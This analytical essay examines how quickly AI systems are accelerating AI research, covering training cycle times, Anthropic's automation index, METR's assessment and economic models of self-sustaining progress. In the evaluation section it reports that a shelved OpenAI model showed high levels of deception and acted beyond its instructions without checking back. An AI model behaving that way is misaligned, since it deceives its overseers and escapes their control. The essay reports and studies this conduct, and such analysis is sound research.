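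Neon's scores fit that explanation. It gained only one point over Gemini 4 Carbon on Artificial Analysis' overall index, which is a small gain for a new base model. It also costs 25 percent less per token and produces text about twice as fast. Google could have achieved that by training a smaller network to imitate a larger one, or by running the same network on better software. *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) also emphasises frontier-level ability at a lower cost.

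OpenAI has kept a similar pace. According to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), it released GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026 and two more GPT-6 models, Sol and Luna, later that month, and planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October.

Release dates also come too late to show when a model starts helping with research. Anthropic's chart of code output per engineer gives separate dates for internal access to Claude Mythos Preview and its later release. OpenAI was already testing Astra on August 7, about a month before customers could use it.

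Governments can widen this gap. Stan (2026) reports in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release* that in June 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, with officials approving access customer by customer. Restricting customers need not stop a company's own researchers from using the model, so longer waits between releases need not lengthen the feedback loop.

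### Retraining an existing model

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, often on a modest set of examples. The agents in *PostTrainBench* fine-tuned small models in ten hours. Fine-tuning a frontier model needs far more chips and more careful checking, so a cycle at a large laboratory probably takes days to weeks.

Reinforcement learning at full scale takes longer, perhaps one to two months per round, judging by the release dates of OpenAI's Astra models. GPT-6 Astra came out in September, GPT-6.1 was due in October, and GPT-6.2 was available by November 18, when Artificial Analysis ranked it. This estimate assumes that the models were successive rounds of post-training on one base, as their names suggest. A round could take longer than that, because one team can start on the next version while another is still finishing the last.

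### A new pretraining run

In March 2025, Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch* put the time to train a leading model at about three months and the gap between frontier models at one to two years. Named releases now arrive within weeks of one another, but training runs do not seem to have become shorter since then.

Epoch AI found in 2025 that training time for the largest language models had multiplied by about 1.4 each year since 2020, based on 38 models. Its longer series, which covers notable AI models of all kinds since 2010, shows training time multiplying by 1.2 each year. That series excludes fine-tuned models, so frequent minor releases do not distort it. If Forethought's three-month figure had multiplied by 1.4 each year, a frontier run would take a little over five months by December 2026.

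Gemini 4 may have taken less time. Google announced the pretraining run on July 21, and Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists a card for Gemini 4 Argon dated October 13, twelve weeks later. If Argon came from that run, Google finished pretraining, post-training and evaluation in those twelve weeks, though the run may have started before the announcement. Three to five months is a reasonable estimate for late 2026, but it rests on one extrapolated trend and one run whose start date is uncertain.

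Estimates of the time between pretraining runs are harder to update, because companies seldom announce a run while it is under way. A laboratory also has to find and test ideas before the run, then post-train and evaluate the model afterwards. The whole cycle probably takes six months to a year.

Training runs cannot usefully keep growing longer. A laboratory that starts a run early gets more months of computation, but it commits itself to older chips and older methods. Suppose it has a fixed budget and a fixed deadline. If chips and algorithms together improve by a factor of *g* each year, and the run lasts *L* years, the useful amount of training is proportional to

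*L* × *g*^(−*L*)

The best length for a training run is 1/ln(*g*) years, where *g* is the factor by which algorithms and the computing power a dollar buys together improve each year. Epoch AI estimates that algorithms improve by a factor of 3 a year and computing power per dollar by a factor of 1.35, so *g* is 4.05 and the best length is 8.6 months, which is also Epoch AI's central estimate. If past trends continue, training times would reach that length around May 2027, with a plausible range of August 2025 to September 2029.

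In this formula, a run of six or twelve months gets only about 6 percent less useful training than a run of the best length. The best length gets shorter as research speeds up, because a laboratory loses more by committing early. If algorithms improved ninefold a year instead of threefold, the best length would drop to about 4.8 months.

### Chips, data centres and factories

OpenAI and Broadcom spent nine months getting the Jalapeño chip to tape-out, when the finished design goes to the factory. Before the chip can run AI researchers, the factory still has to make the first samples, engineers have to test them and perhaps correct the design, and a data centre has to install the finished chips. These steps probably bring the whole cycle to around two years.

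A new data centre can be set up within months. In 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI installed 100,000 AI chips in a former factory in Memphis in 122 days. A site that needs a new building and new power lines takes longer, and a chip plant takes longer still. The manufacturer TSMC announced its first plant in Arizona in May 2020 and started volume production there four and a half years later, in the last quarter of 2024. Anthropic lists the pace of chip fabrication and power grid expansion among the things that might limit AI progress more than intelligence does.

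### The cycle times compared

The first table shows how long the whole cycle takes for each kind of improvement, with a materials sample and a drug for comparison. Asterisks mark estimates.

| Improvement | Whole cycle | Dated evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffold or prompt change | Hours | Zhang and colleagues, 2025: 80 rounds in about two weeks |
| Faster kernel | Hours to days* | *KernelEvolve*, 2025; Google DeepMind, 2025 |
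| Fine-tuning | Days to weeks* | Rank and colleagues, 2026: ten hours for a small model |
| Reinforcement-learning post-training | One to two months* | Gangwar, 2026, and Artificial Analysis, 2026: spacing of Astra versions |
| New pretraining run | Six months to a year* | Forethought, 2025; Epoch AI, 2025; MindStudio on a run announced in July 2026 |
| New chip generation | Around two years* | OpenAI, 2026: nine months to tape-out |
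| New data centre | Four months to several years* | xAI, 2024: 122 days in an existing building |
| New chip plant | Four to five years* | TSMC, 2020 to 2024: first Arizona plant |
| One sample of a new battery material | About 22 hours | Fei and colleagues, 2026 |
| Clinical trials of one drug | Ten years | IQVIA, 2026: median for 2025 |

The second table divides the AI cycles into stages. Most of its entries are estimates, since companies rarely report the stages separately.

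| Improvement | Finding the idea | Testing it | Training or building | Evaluation | Putting it to use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaffold or prompt change | Minutes* | Hours | None | Hours* | Same day* |
| Faster kernel | Minutes per proposal* | Hours to days | None | Hours* | Next job* |
| Fine-tuning | Hours* | Hours to days* | Hours to days* | Days* | Same day* |
| Reinforcement-learning post-training | Days to weeks* | Weeks* | Weeks* | Days to weeks* | Days* |
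| New pretraining run | Weeks to months* | Months* | Three to five months* | Weeks to months, including post-training* | Days* |
| New chip generation | Months* | Rest of the nine months to tape-out | Six months or more* | Months* | Months* |
| New data centre | Months of planning* | None | Four months or more | Weeks* | Days* |
| New chip plant | A year or more of planning* | Months of trial production* | Years | Months* | Months to install the chips* |

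Some other sciences also have short cycles. The Berkeley laboratory takes 22 hours per sample, which is in the same range as fine-tuning a small model. Drug development is much slower. Its trials take ten years, nearly all of which is evaluation, and an AI laboratory with a nine-month pretraining cycle could complete 13 cycles in that time.

### Evaluation can hold back a finished model

AI evaluation takes far less time than a clinical trial, but it can still keep a finished model from being released. On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that the model had shown what the company considered high levels of deception and had gone beyond its instructions without checking back. Beaumont (2026) reports in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that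 the model had also become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to balance that ability against unauthorised behaviour.

Persistence is valuable in an automated researcher that works alone for many hours, so the tests held back the kind of improvement that would have strengthened the feedback loop.

Customers had GPT-6.2 Astra by November 18, at most seven weeks after the cancelled model could have appeared. It is less clear how much time OpenAI's own research lost. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, wanted development to be safe "no matter whether that's in the company, or when we ship it", which suggests that the same faults would also restrict internal use.

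Two earlier episodes directly slowed work inside OpenAI. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes one of them, in which a model for long-running tasks, already in use by a limited group of staff, failed in ways that existing tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from the failures, and improved the training and monitoring before restoring limited use. Release dates would not show this interruption, although it came at the stage when a new model starts to help with research.

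The other episode came in August, after early signs of Astra's hacking ability and a security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release. On August 18, the largest planned run was still on hold while staff gathered evidence from smaller runs, and many other jobs with Astra were waiting to move to more secure computers. OpenAI acknowledged "great cost and delays to frontier research".

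Some of the overhead is permanent. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the inference compute of the work it covers. A laboratory with no spare chips would need about a fifth more time for that part of the work.

OpenAI wants to check models earlier as well as more strictly. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published the day the company confirmed the cancellation, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. In November, its *Managing frontier AI risk* described separate safeguards for research, internal use and public release, and acknowledged that stricter requirements slow the company's releases. Earlier checks add time at the start of a run, but they could save the months a laboratory loses when it finds a serious fault at the end.

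### What laboratories can shorten

Automated researchers can speed up the search for ideas and the repair of failures. In Anthropic's project on using a weaker model to supervise a stronger one, two human researchers took about a week to close 23 percent of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's best. Claude agents closed 97 percent with 800 hours of combined work, which ten agents running in parallel could do in a little over three days. Claude also took about two hours to find the debugging flag that had been crashing Anthropic's training jobs, a search that would normally take two to three days.

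Savings of this size matter a great deal for scaffolds and kernels, where finding and testing an improvement takes up almost the whole cycle. They matter much less for pretraining, where saving a week shortens a nine-month cycle by less than 3 percent.

A laboratory can shorten training by using a gain in training efficiency for a shorter run instead of a smarter model, as Forethought points out. It can also spread a run over more chips, and Epoch AI thinks engineers could add newly bought chips partway through. But each update in a run builds on the one before, so extra chips help only as far as engineers can divide the work within an update.

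Reusing a pretrained base model avoids the longest training stage. If a laboratory pretrains a new base model every nine months and completes a round of post-training every six weeks, it gets about six rounds from each one. Each round can use better data, graders and reinforcement-learning methods, but a new network architecture normally has to wait for the next pretraining run.

Laboratories can also overlap the stages by improving methods while the next model trains, although Forethought's simple model treats software research and training as consecutive steps. Suppose preparation takes three months, training three and evaluation one. Done one after another, these stages produce a model every seven months. If each preparation starts as soon as the last one ends, a new model arrives every three months. But an improvement found at the start of preparation still takes seven months to reach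 the automated researchers, and one found just after training starts has to wait for the next run.

Overlap therefore makes new models more frequent without shortening any single cycle. This affects how far the feedback can accelerate, because each automated researcher helps prepare a successor before it can benefit from the latest discoveries.

Other waits are part of the work itself. A model that learns from day-long tasks normally has to finish an attempt before it gets a score, however many other attempts run at the same time. Similarly, if a safety test is looking for a fault that appears only after an agent has worked for three days, testers with more computers can watch more agents at once, but they still have to wait three days.

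## How much of AI research AI systems now do

Automated researchers can save time only on the work they do. AI companies have begun to publish figures on this. At Anthropic, Claude leads 26 percent of the research, engineers produce over 45 times as much code as in 2024, and models are improving about twice as fast as before. These figures can all be true, though they seem hard to reconcile, because they measure different things.

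| What a figure can measure | The question it answers | Available figures |
|---|---|---|
| Activity | How much AI is at work? | Anthropic's automation index; OpenAI's compute for coding models |
| Output | How much more do researchers produce? | Code per engineer; staff surveys; controlled trials |
| Research progress | How fast are the models improving? | Indexes that combine many benchmarks |
| Progress caused by AI | How much slower would progress be without AI? | One outside estimate, for Anthropic |

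A laboratory could run ten times as many agents as last year, produce twice as much useful code, and improve its models only 1.3 times as fast. Part of the speedup in model improvement might come from buying more chips.

### Anthropic's automation index

The most detailed figure on activity comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026. It uses a scale that Epoch AI devised, similar to the one for self-driving cars. At AL0, people work without AI. Over the next three levels, AI assists, then collaborates, then leads. At AL4, AI completes most of a task from a high-level instruction while people only supervise, and at AL5 no person takes part.

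The Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes how Anthropic made the index. The company sampled about 15,000 model-development tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into a tree of 542 categories, 378 of them at the finest level. Claude investigated how people and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model then assigned the automation level.

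By August, Claude led 26 percent of the work, up from under 1 percent in February. It led or collaborated on more than 90 percent, and did none fully autonomously. *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a Reuters report on KSL, dates the 1 percent figure to March, but the rise took about half a year either way.

The index measures who does the work, and it can't easily be converted into a speed-up. If the tasks Claude leads used to take 26 percent of researchers' time and now took none, with nothing else changed, Amdahl's law would give an overall speed-up of only 1.35 times. The real figure could be higher, because Claude also helps with most of the remaining work, or lower, because supervising agents takes time.

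The steepness of the rise also depends on where the line between collaborating and leading is drawn. If Claude went from doing slightly less than most of a task to slightly more, and did so on many tasks at once, the index would jump even though the work had changed little. Claude also did the rating, and if it exaggerated Claude's part, the 26 percent would be too high. The trend would be less distorted if the error was the same at both dates.

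Some of the work Claude leads may be work that nobody would otherwise have done. Such work raises AI's share of the total without freeing any researcher's time. In April, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes for one class of software errors at Anthropic, which the supervising engineer thought would have taken a person four years.

OpenAI's main disclosure also concerns activity. In July 2026 it said that the share of research compute running internal coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. This shows that staff found the models worth a lot of computing power, but not how much the models contributed to research, since an agent that spends a night on a hopeless idea can use as much compute as one that finds a better training method. The count of agents working on Anthropic's main internal platform, roughly 30,000 at any one time in August according to KSL, has the same limitation.

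### What eight times as much code is worth

In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer at Anthropic merged 8 times as much code per day as in 2024. The company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. In its stock-market prospectus, Anthropic put the third-quarter figure at over 45 times the 2024 level.

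Kwa (2026), a METR researcher whose colleagues do not all agree with the analysis, tried to work out how much more research the eightfold rise represents. The simplest version of the model is

research output = (code)^*β* × (everything else)^(1 − *β*)

Here *β* is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI, which Kwa takes to be about half. "Everything else" includes thinking, writing and talking to colleagues. If code rises 8-fold and everything else stays the same, research output rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.83.

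The formula assumes that extra code can partly make up for a shortage of other work. Kwa checked what happens if it makes up for less, or for more:

- If extra code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers move their time away from coding. Code could then have risen 8-fold only if each hour of coding had become about 23 times as productive. Research output rises 2.75 times.
- If it is a good substitute, researchers spend most of their time coding, and each hour need only have become about 5 times as productive. Research output rises 2.91 times.

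The two effects nearly cancel at 8-fold, so the estimate hardly depends on which case is right. At 45-fold they no longer cancel, and the simple formula gives 6.7 while the same two alternatives give about 3.7 and 12. The third-quarter figure, though more impressive, is therefore much harder to interpret than the second-quarter one.

All these estimates assume that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. In a METR trial from early 2025, ten developers wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as much code per task when they were free to use AI. Kwa's central estimate from that trial is 1.83 times. If Anthropic's code has become wordier by the same factor, the 8-fold rise shrinks to about 4.4-fold. A more detailed version of the model, in which AI speeds up routine code more than important code, then gives a gain in research output of between 1.84 and 2.08 times.

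Researchers also have agents write things they would never have written by hand, such as a tool at METR that draws a map of all the tasks in a project. Kwa considered such problems and arrived at a central estimate of about 2.5 times for the effect of coding agents. This estimate excludes help with work other than coding, which would raise the total.

### What researchers report, and what trials found

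In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 people on its research teams how much more they produced with Claude Mythos Preview than they would without any AI model. The median answer was about 4 times as much. The question covered only the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway, which should exclude much of the low-value extra work. Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower.

However, "four times as much output" is ambiguous. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by Ryan Greenblatt, distinguishes several meanings. It could mean that AI helps the company as much as having every employee think, type and hold meetings four times as fast. It could also mean that AI helps as much as having four times as many employees, which is a smaller benefit because forty people rarely finish a project four times as fast as ten. Or it could mean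 that last week's work would have taken four times as long without AI. This is even weaker evidence of AI's benefit, because people with AI choose tasks that AI is good at. Greenblatt guessed that the speed-up in the first sense was about 1.55 times in April.

METR's early-2025 trial is the best-known reason to distrust such self-reports. METR randomly chose which real programming tasks experienced open-source developers were allowed to use AI on. The developers thought AI had made them about 20 percent faster, but on average it had made them about 20 percent slower, as Kwa recounts, partly because they had little experience with the tools.

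The trial tested models from the era of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so it is a poor guide to what AI does for researchers now. In later METR surveys, engineers and researchers reported working around twice as fast on average. METR could not check this with another randomised trial, the most reliable way to measure a speedup, because developers had become too unwilling to work without AI. Their reluctance suggests that AI does help them.

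In May 2026, METR criticised an earlier Anthropic survey on similar grounds. Anthropic's February risk report had argued that Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily automate the jobs of entry-level researchers. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the argument depended mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR objected to the small sample, the coarse answer options and the framing of the questions, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but thought the survey was weak evidence for this.

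The March poll had eight times as many respondents, but they were still estimating from memory how they would have worked without AI. Anthropic acknowledges that many respondents may not have thought carefully about possible biases.

### From faster researchers to faster progress

Even if researchers do work four times as fast, models need not improve four times as fast, because research also takes experiment compute. Redwood Research uses this rule of thumb:

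speed of algorithmic research = (researcher speed-up)^0.55 × (growth in experiment compute)^0.45

If researchers work four times as fast with no extra compute, algorithmic research goes about 2.15 times as fast. Greenblatt attributes two-thirds of AI progress to better algorithms and a third to larger training runs, so overall progress goes about 1.75 times as fast. Greenblatt's own guess is that researchers work 1.55 times as fast, which would make overall progress only about 1.2 times as fast.

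People who accept this picture disagree about how much faster researchers would have to work to double the overall pace of progress. Greenblatt estimates about 5.3 times as fast. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates about 10 times, partly because faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner. In April Anthropic estimated that a doubling would take roughly ten times the speed-up it was seeing, which would be about 40 times if it meant the poll's figure. Measuring output therefore cannot show how fast progress is, so it makes more sense to measure the models.

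### Whether models are improving faster

Between August and October 2026, METR assessed how much AI research at Anthropic had sped up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the closest look any outsider has published at a laboratory's pace of research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks on the assessment, holding about fifteen interviews and studying internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use Anthropic's models for free.

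The main published evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR concludes overall that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

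Other reasonable ways of doing the analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from other developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR says the drop may be because the index understated Anthropic's earlier models or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

Adding newer, unreleased internal models to the chart raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that these models make it hard to maintain that Mythos Preview was a single jump with the same pace before and after it, as one could argue from public models alone.

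All of this concerns well-specified tasks, which are the kind that benchmarks contain. Models could be improving more slowly at open-ended work.

Outsiders also can't see more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it to withhold information that might help competitors. METR was free to publish its main conclusions, but much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be interpreted in more than one way.

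Anthropic's estimates had been rising towards the same figure. In April the company put the acceleration from AI "well short of" a lasting doubling. Its public risk report in August described research as significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less sure of this in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below 2, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

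The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either number. It attracted attention because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling of progress that is plausibly due to AI. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks its findings show that Anthropic has already crossed that threshold. Anthropic told investors only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

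### Whether AI is the cause

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, so if the pace has doubled, it would have risen by about a fifth without AI. According to Globaia, METR found that the speed-up comes mainly from AI helping human researchers, and that AI cannot yet make major advances on its own in the parts of model training that matter most.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR reviewed internal data on Anthropic's training compute and is confident that faster growth in that compute does not explain the acceleration. Compute was an obvious alternative explanation because Mythos Preview was reportedly larger than Anthropic's earlier models, and a burst of spending on training could have produced a one-time jump.

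A change in training methods is harder to rule out. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began to rise about 90 percent faster in April 2024. This roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which developers train with reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. Coding agents were too weak at the time to have caused the speedup.

*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a blogger's comment thread, splits that trend by company. OpenAI's models account for the acceleration in 2024. Anthropic's progress didn't speed up until late 2025, when its pace roughly doubled. Each company sped up once, by a similar factor, and Anthropic may have been later to make large-scale reinforcement learning work.

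This explanation fits the public data well. METR partly agrees with it, because METR thinks causes other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025, but disagrees about what has kept the pace high since then. Cotra notes that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for crediting AI. So the public evidence that Anthropic's models are improving faster is considerably better than the public evidence that AI is the reason.

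Later data should help distinguish the two explanations. A one-time change in methods would leave progress at a steady, higher rate, whereas help from AI should grow as the agents improve. OpenAI also relies heavily on coding agents, so if agents caused Anthropic's acceleration, progress in OpenAI's models should accelerate a second time. nostalgebraist sees no sign of this so far, though the data are sparse.

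### Measures that are still missing

Chan and colleagues propose 14 measures of automation and its effects, several of which would fill gaps in the existing figures. One of the more useful is how researchers divide their time. In Kwa's model, an 8-fold rise in code means researchers now spend 17 percent of their time coding if extra code is a poor substitute for other work, and 83 percent if it is a good one. Time records would show which case is closer. They would be even more useful for the 45-fold figure, because the two cases give very different answers there.

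Headcount would show how much of a company's progress comes from hiring. The capital share, the part of research spending that goes to machines rather than staff, would show whether AI is taking over work that companies used to pay people to do.

Chan and colleagues also want companies to measure safety research separately from research that makes models more capable, because AI might speed up one more than the other. Anthropic has published one measurement of this kind. According to KSL, in a sample week in July, safety research used about 6 percent of Anthropic's compute for AI research and 12 percent of the compute for research that AI itself carried out. These figures measure only compute use, so they don't show which kind of research is advancing faster.

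Companies have commercial reasons to keep some of these numbers private, as the redactions in METR's report show. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies report the sensitive ones to governments in confidence, possibly to be published only as industry-wide totals. Totals would protect each company's secrets, but they could hide differences like the one between OpenAI and Anthropic, which might help identify what is causing the acceleration.

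## When feedback outweighs the growing difficulty of research

Anthropic's models are probably improving about twice as fast as before, but the company has also been buying chips and hiring people. Acceleration is self-sustaining only if progress would keep speeding up after staff and computing power stopped growing. That depends on whether each improvement speeds researchers up by more than the added difficulty of finding the next one slows them down.

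### Why a loop alone is not enough

An elasticity is the percentage by which an output changes when one input rises by 1 percent and the others stay the same. If 1 percent more researchers make 0.6 percent more discoveries, the elasticity of discoveries to researchers is 0.6.

In 1995 the economist Charles Jones proposed a model of how research produces ideas. Applied to AI, it is

efficiency gained per year = *L*^*λ* × *A*^(1 − *β*)

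Here *A* is algorithmic efficiency and *L* is research labour. The elasticity of discoveries to labour is *λ*, which is usually below 1 because researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. The elasticity of new discoveries to past ones is 1 − *β*, so the higher *β* is, the faster ideas get harder to find.

Suppose *β* is 0.5 and the number of researchers is fixed. Past discoveries then help with new ones, so once efficiency has doubled, the same researchers add 41 percent more efficiency each year than before. This is a feedback loop, but growth still slows down. To keep growing at the same percentage rate, a laboratory that has doubled its efficiency must add twice as much each year, but it adds only 1.41 times as much, so its growth rate falls by 29 percent. If *β* is 1, past discoveries give no help, and each doubling takes twice as long as the one before.

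In this model, a field whose ideas get harder to find can grow steadily only by adding researchers, as the chip industry did. AI may have followed the same pattern. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) reports that private investment in AI startups rose from $7 billion in 2012 to $40 billion in 2018, and cites the extra money as a likely reason algorithmic progress kept its pace.

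### Adding AI researchers to the model

Cunningham and colleagues add a second path from past discoveries to new ones. Better algorithms make models more capable, and more capable models find more improvements. The strength of a path is the product of the elasticities along it. For example, if 1 percent more efficiency makes models 2 percent more capable, and each 1 percent gain in capability leads to 0.3 percent more discoveries, the path has a strength of 2 × 0.3 = 0.6.

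With *β* at 0.5, the direct path from old discoveries to new ones has a strength of 0.5, so the two paths together come to 1.1. A 1 percent gain in efficiency now makes researchers add 1.1 percent more efficiency each year. The yearly gain has grown by more than efficiency itself, so the growth rate has gone up. With staff and computing power fixed, progress therefore accelerates if

(discoveries → discoveries) + (efficiency → capability) × (capability → discoveries) > 1

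where each arrow stands for an elasticity. The table shows the three possible outcomes, assuming that the elasticities stay constant.

| Sum of the paths | Result | Growth rate after efficiency has doubled ten times |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | Progress slows down | A quarter of the original rate |
| 1 | Progress continues at a steady percentage rate | Unchanged |
| 1.2 | Progress accelerates by itself | Four times the original rate |

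AI researchers can make a large difference even if the sum stays below the threshold of 1. With only the direct path of 0.5, the growth rate after ten doublings would be 1/32 of the original, but if AI raises the sum to 0.8, it would be 1/4. A sum above 1 can also fall back below 1, as it does at the end of a growth spurt.

Davidson and colleagues derived a similar condition for chips and software, but theirs also includes feedback loops through hardware and money. Those loops are slower, so Cunningham and colleagues leave them out of their calibration.

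### A calibration for 2026

To compare the condition with data, Cunningham and colleagues subtract the direct path from both sides and rearrange what remains into a product of three terms:

return to research × (capability → research effort) × (efficiency → capability) > 1

Research effort combines human researchers, AI researchers and experiment compute. The return to research is the *r* from Forethought's three loops, applied here to algorithmic efficiency. During steady growth, it equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that efficiency and effort each roughly tripled every year, which gives a return of 1.

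Cunningham and colleagues measure capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, an arbitrary scale that Epoch AI set so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Across many models, multiplying training compute by *e* (about 2.72) goes with a gain of about 6.5 points, so doubling it goes with a gain of about 4.5. They assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds the same 4.5 points, because a laboratory then gets twice as much out of the same training compute.

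With a return of 1, a laboratory that has doubled its efficiency needs twice the research effort to double it again in the same time, so the extra 4.5 points of capability must double research effort. Each point must therefore raise research effort by about 15 percent (1 divided by 6.5), continuously compounded, or about 17 percent as an ordinary percentage. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made its research about 15 percent more productive.

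Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual gain starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its coding agent. Studies had not clearly shown then that AI helped engineers at all. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. If research became four times as productive over those 16 points, as Anthropic's staff survey might suggest, each point raised productivity by about 9 percent. Reaching the threshold would have required a nearly twelvefold gain.

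Cunningham and colleagues conclude that progress is probably not accelerating by itself yet. They also think each point is becoming more valuable, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Two of the nine authors, writing for METR (2026), call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft, and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

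### How the result depends on each input

The productivity gain is the least reliable input. The fourfold figure is probably too high. Accounting for experiment compute with Redwood Research's rule of thumb reduces it to about 2.15-fold, or only 5 percent per point. The survey was also about Mythos Preview rather than Opus 4.8, so 16 points may be the wrong gap to use.

An average over 16 points can also hide a recent rise. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight points, the recent gain would be about 17 percent per point on the same compounded scale, which is above the threshold. With the more cautious 2.15-fold gain, it would be about 10 percent. The data therefore support the claim that the gain has been below the threshold on average since early 2025 better than the claim that it is below the threshold now.

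Estimates of algorithmic progress also differ widely, and the threshold depends on them. The table applies the same formula to several alternative estimates that Cunningham and colleagues list, then shows the effect of two illustrative changes to the other inputs.

| Assumption | Return to research | Gain needed per point |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency triples each year (the calibration) | 1.0 | 15% |
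| It grows 3.5-fold, counting all of training | 1.1 | 13% |
| It grows tenfold, counting all of training | 2.1 | 7% |
| It grows 2.5-fold (pretraining at the largest scale) | 0.8 | 18% |
| It grows 1.5-fold (pretraining at small scale) | 0.4 | 42% |
| It triples, but research effort grows fivefold | 0.7 | 23% |
| It triples, but each doubling adds half as many points | 1.0 | 31% |

If efficiency really grows tenfold a year, a gain of 9 percent per point is already enough. But that growth rate fits badly with the other inputs. Training compute has historically grown four- to fivefold a year. Together with tenfold efficiency growth, that should have raised the index by about 25 points a year, but the best scores have risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI. If each doubling of efficiency adds fewer points, so that the total matches the observed 14, the threshold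 goes back up to about 13 percent per point.

The fivefold row matters because research effort may now be growing faster than the calibration assumes. OpenAI's hundredfold increase in compute for coding models came after the period the efficiency estimates cover, and Cunningham and colleagues leave it out because they do not know what share of spending it represents.

That share also makes it possible to check the productivity gain without a survey. Older estimates of the trade-off between training and inference imply that one point on the index is worth as much as 15 to 30 percent more copies of an AI researcher. If those copies account for a tenth of research spending, 30 percent more of them adds only about 3 percent to total research effort. To add 15 percent, AI researchers would have to account for about half of research spending. With only 15 percent more copies, the gain would fall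 just short of that even if they accounted for all of it. The method assumes that companies divide their budgets sensibly, and the trade-off estimates date from 2023, but a company could settle much of the question by publishing the share of its research spending that goes to AI researchers.

The 4.5 points per doubling may also be too high for a laboratory with fixed computing power, because many past innovations helped mainly in very large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues work through an extreme case in which better algorithms stop helping once they outgrow the available training compute, so progress stalls however good the researchers are. They also suggest that the historical record may exaggerate this problem, because laboratories looked for methods suited to huge runs as a result of their growing computing power. A laboratory that expected no more chips would look for different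 methods.

### If AI did all the research

The calibration concerns AI that helps people. Other researchers have asked what would happen after full automation. If AI researchers do all the work, and every doubling of efficiency doubles their supply, the condition simplifies to *r* being above 1.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued in 2025 that feedback probably does outweigh the growing difficulty of research. Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives their range as 1 to 4 and compares it with other published estimates, whose central values run from 0.83 for computer chess to 1.89 for language models.

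Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Thomas Houlden, starts with an estimate based on computer vision research, where the data is best, and adjusts it in steps.

| Step | *r* after the step |
|---|---|
| In computer vision, efficiency doubled 1.4 times for each doubling of researchers | 1.4 |
| Better training also makes AI researchers smarter | 2.8 |
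| Post-training and scaffolds improve too | 4 |
| Experiment compute stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers can no longer pick easy gains at each new scale of hardware | 1.7 |
| Returns worsen by 2030 as the best gains run out | 1.2 |

Each adjustment is a judgement, and several are large enough to decide whether the estimate clears the threshold. Accounting for smarter researchers, for example, doubles the estimate. Without that adjustment, it would be about 0.6, well below the threshold. Forethought uses a range of 0.4 to 3.6, which gives about a 60 percent chance that progress would accelerate after full automation.

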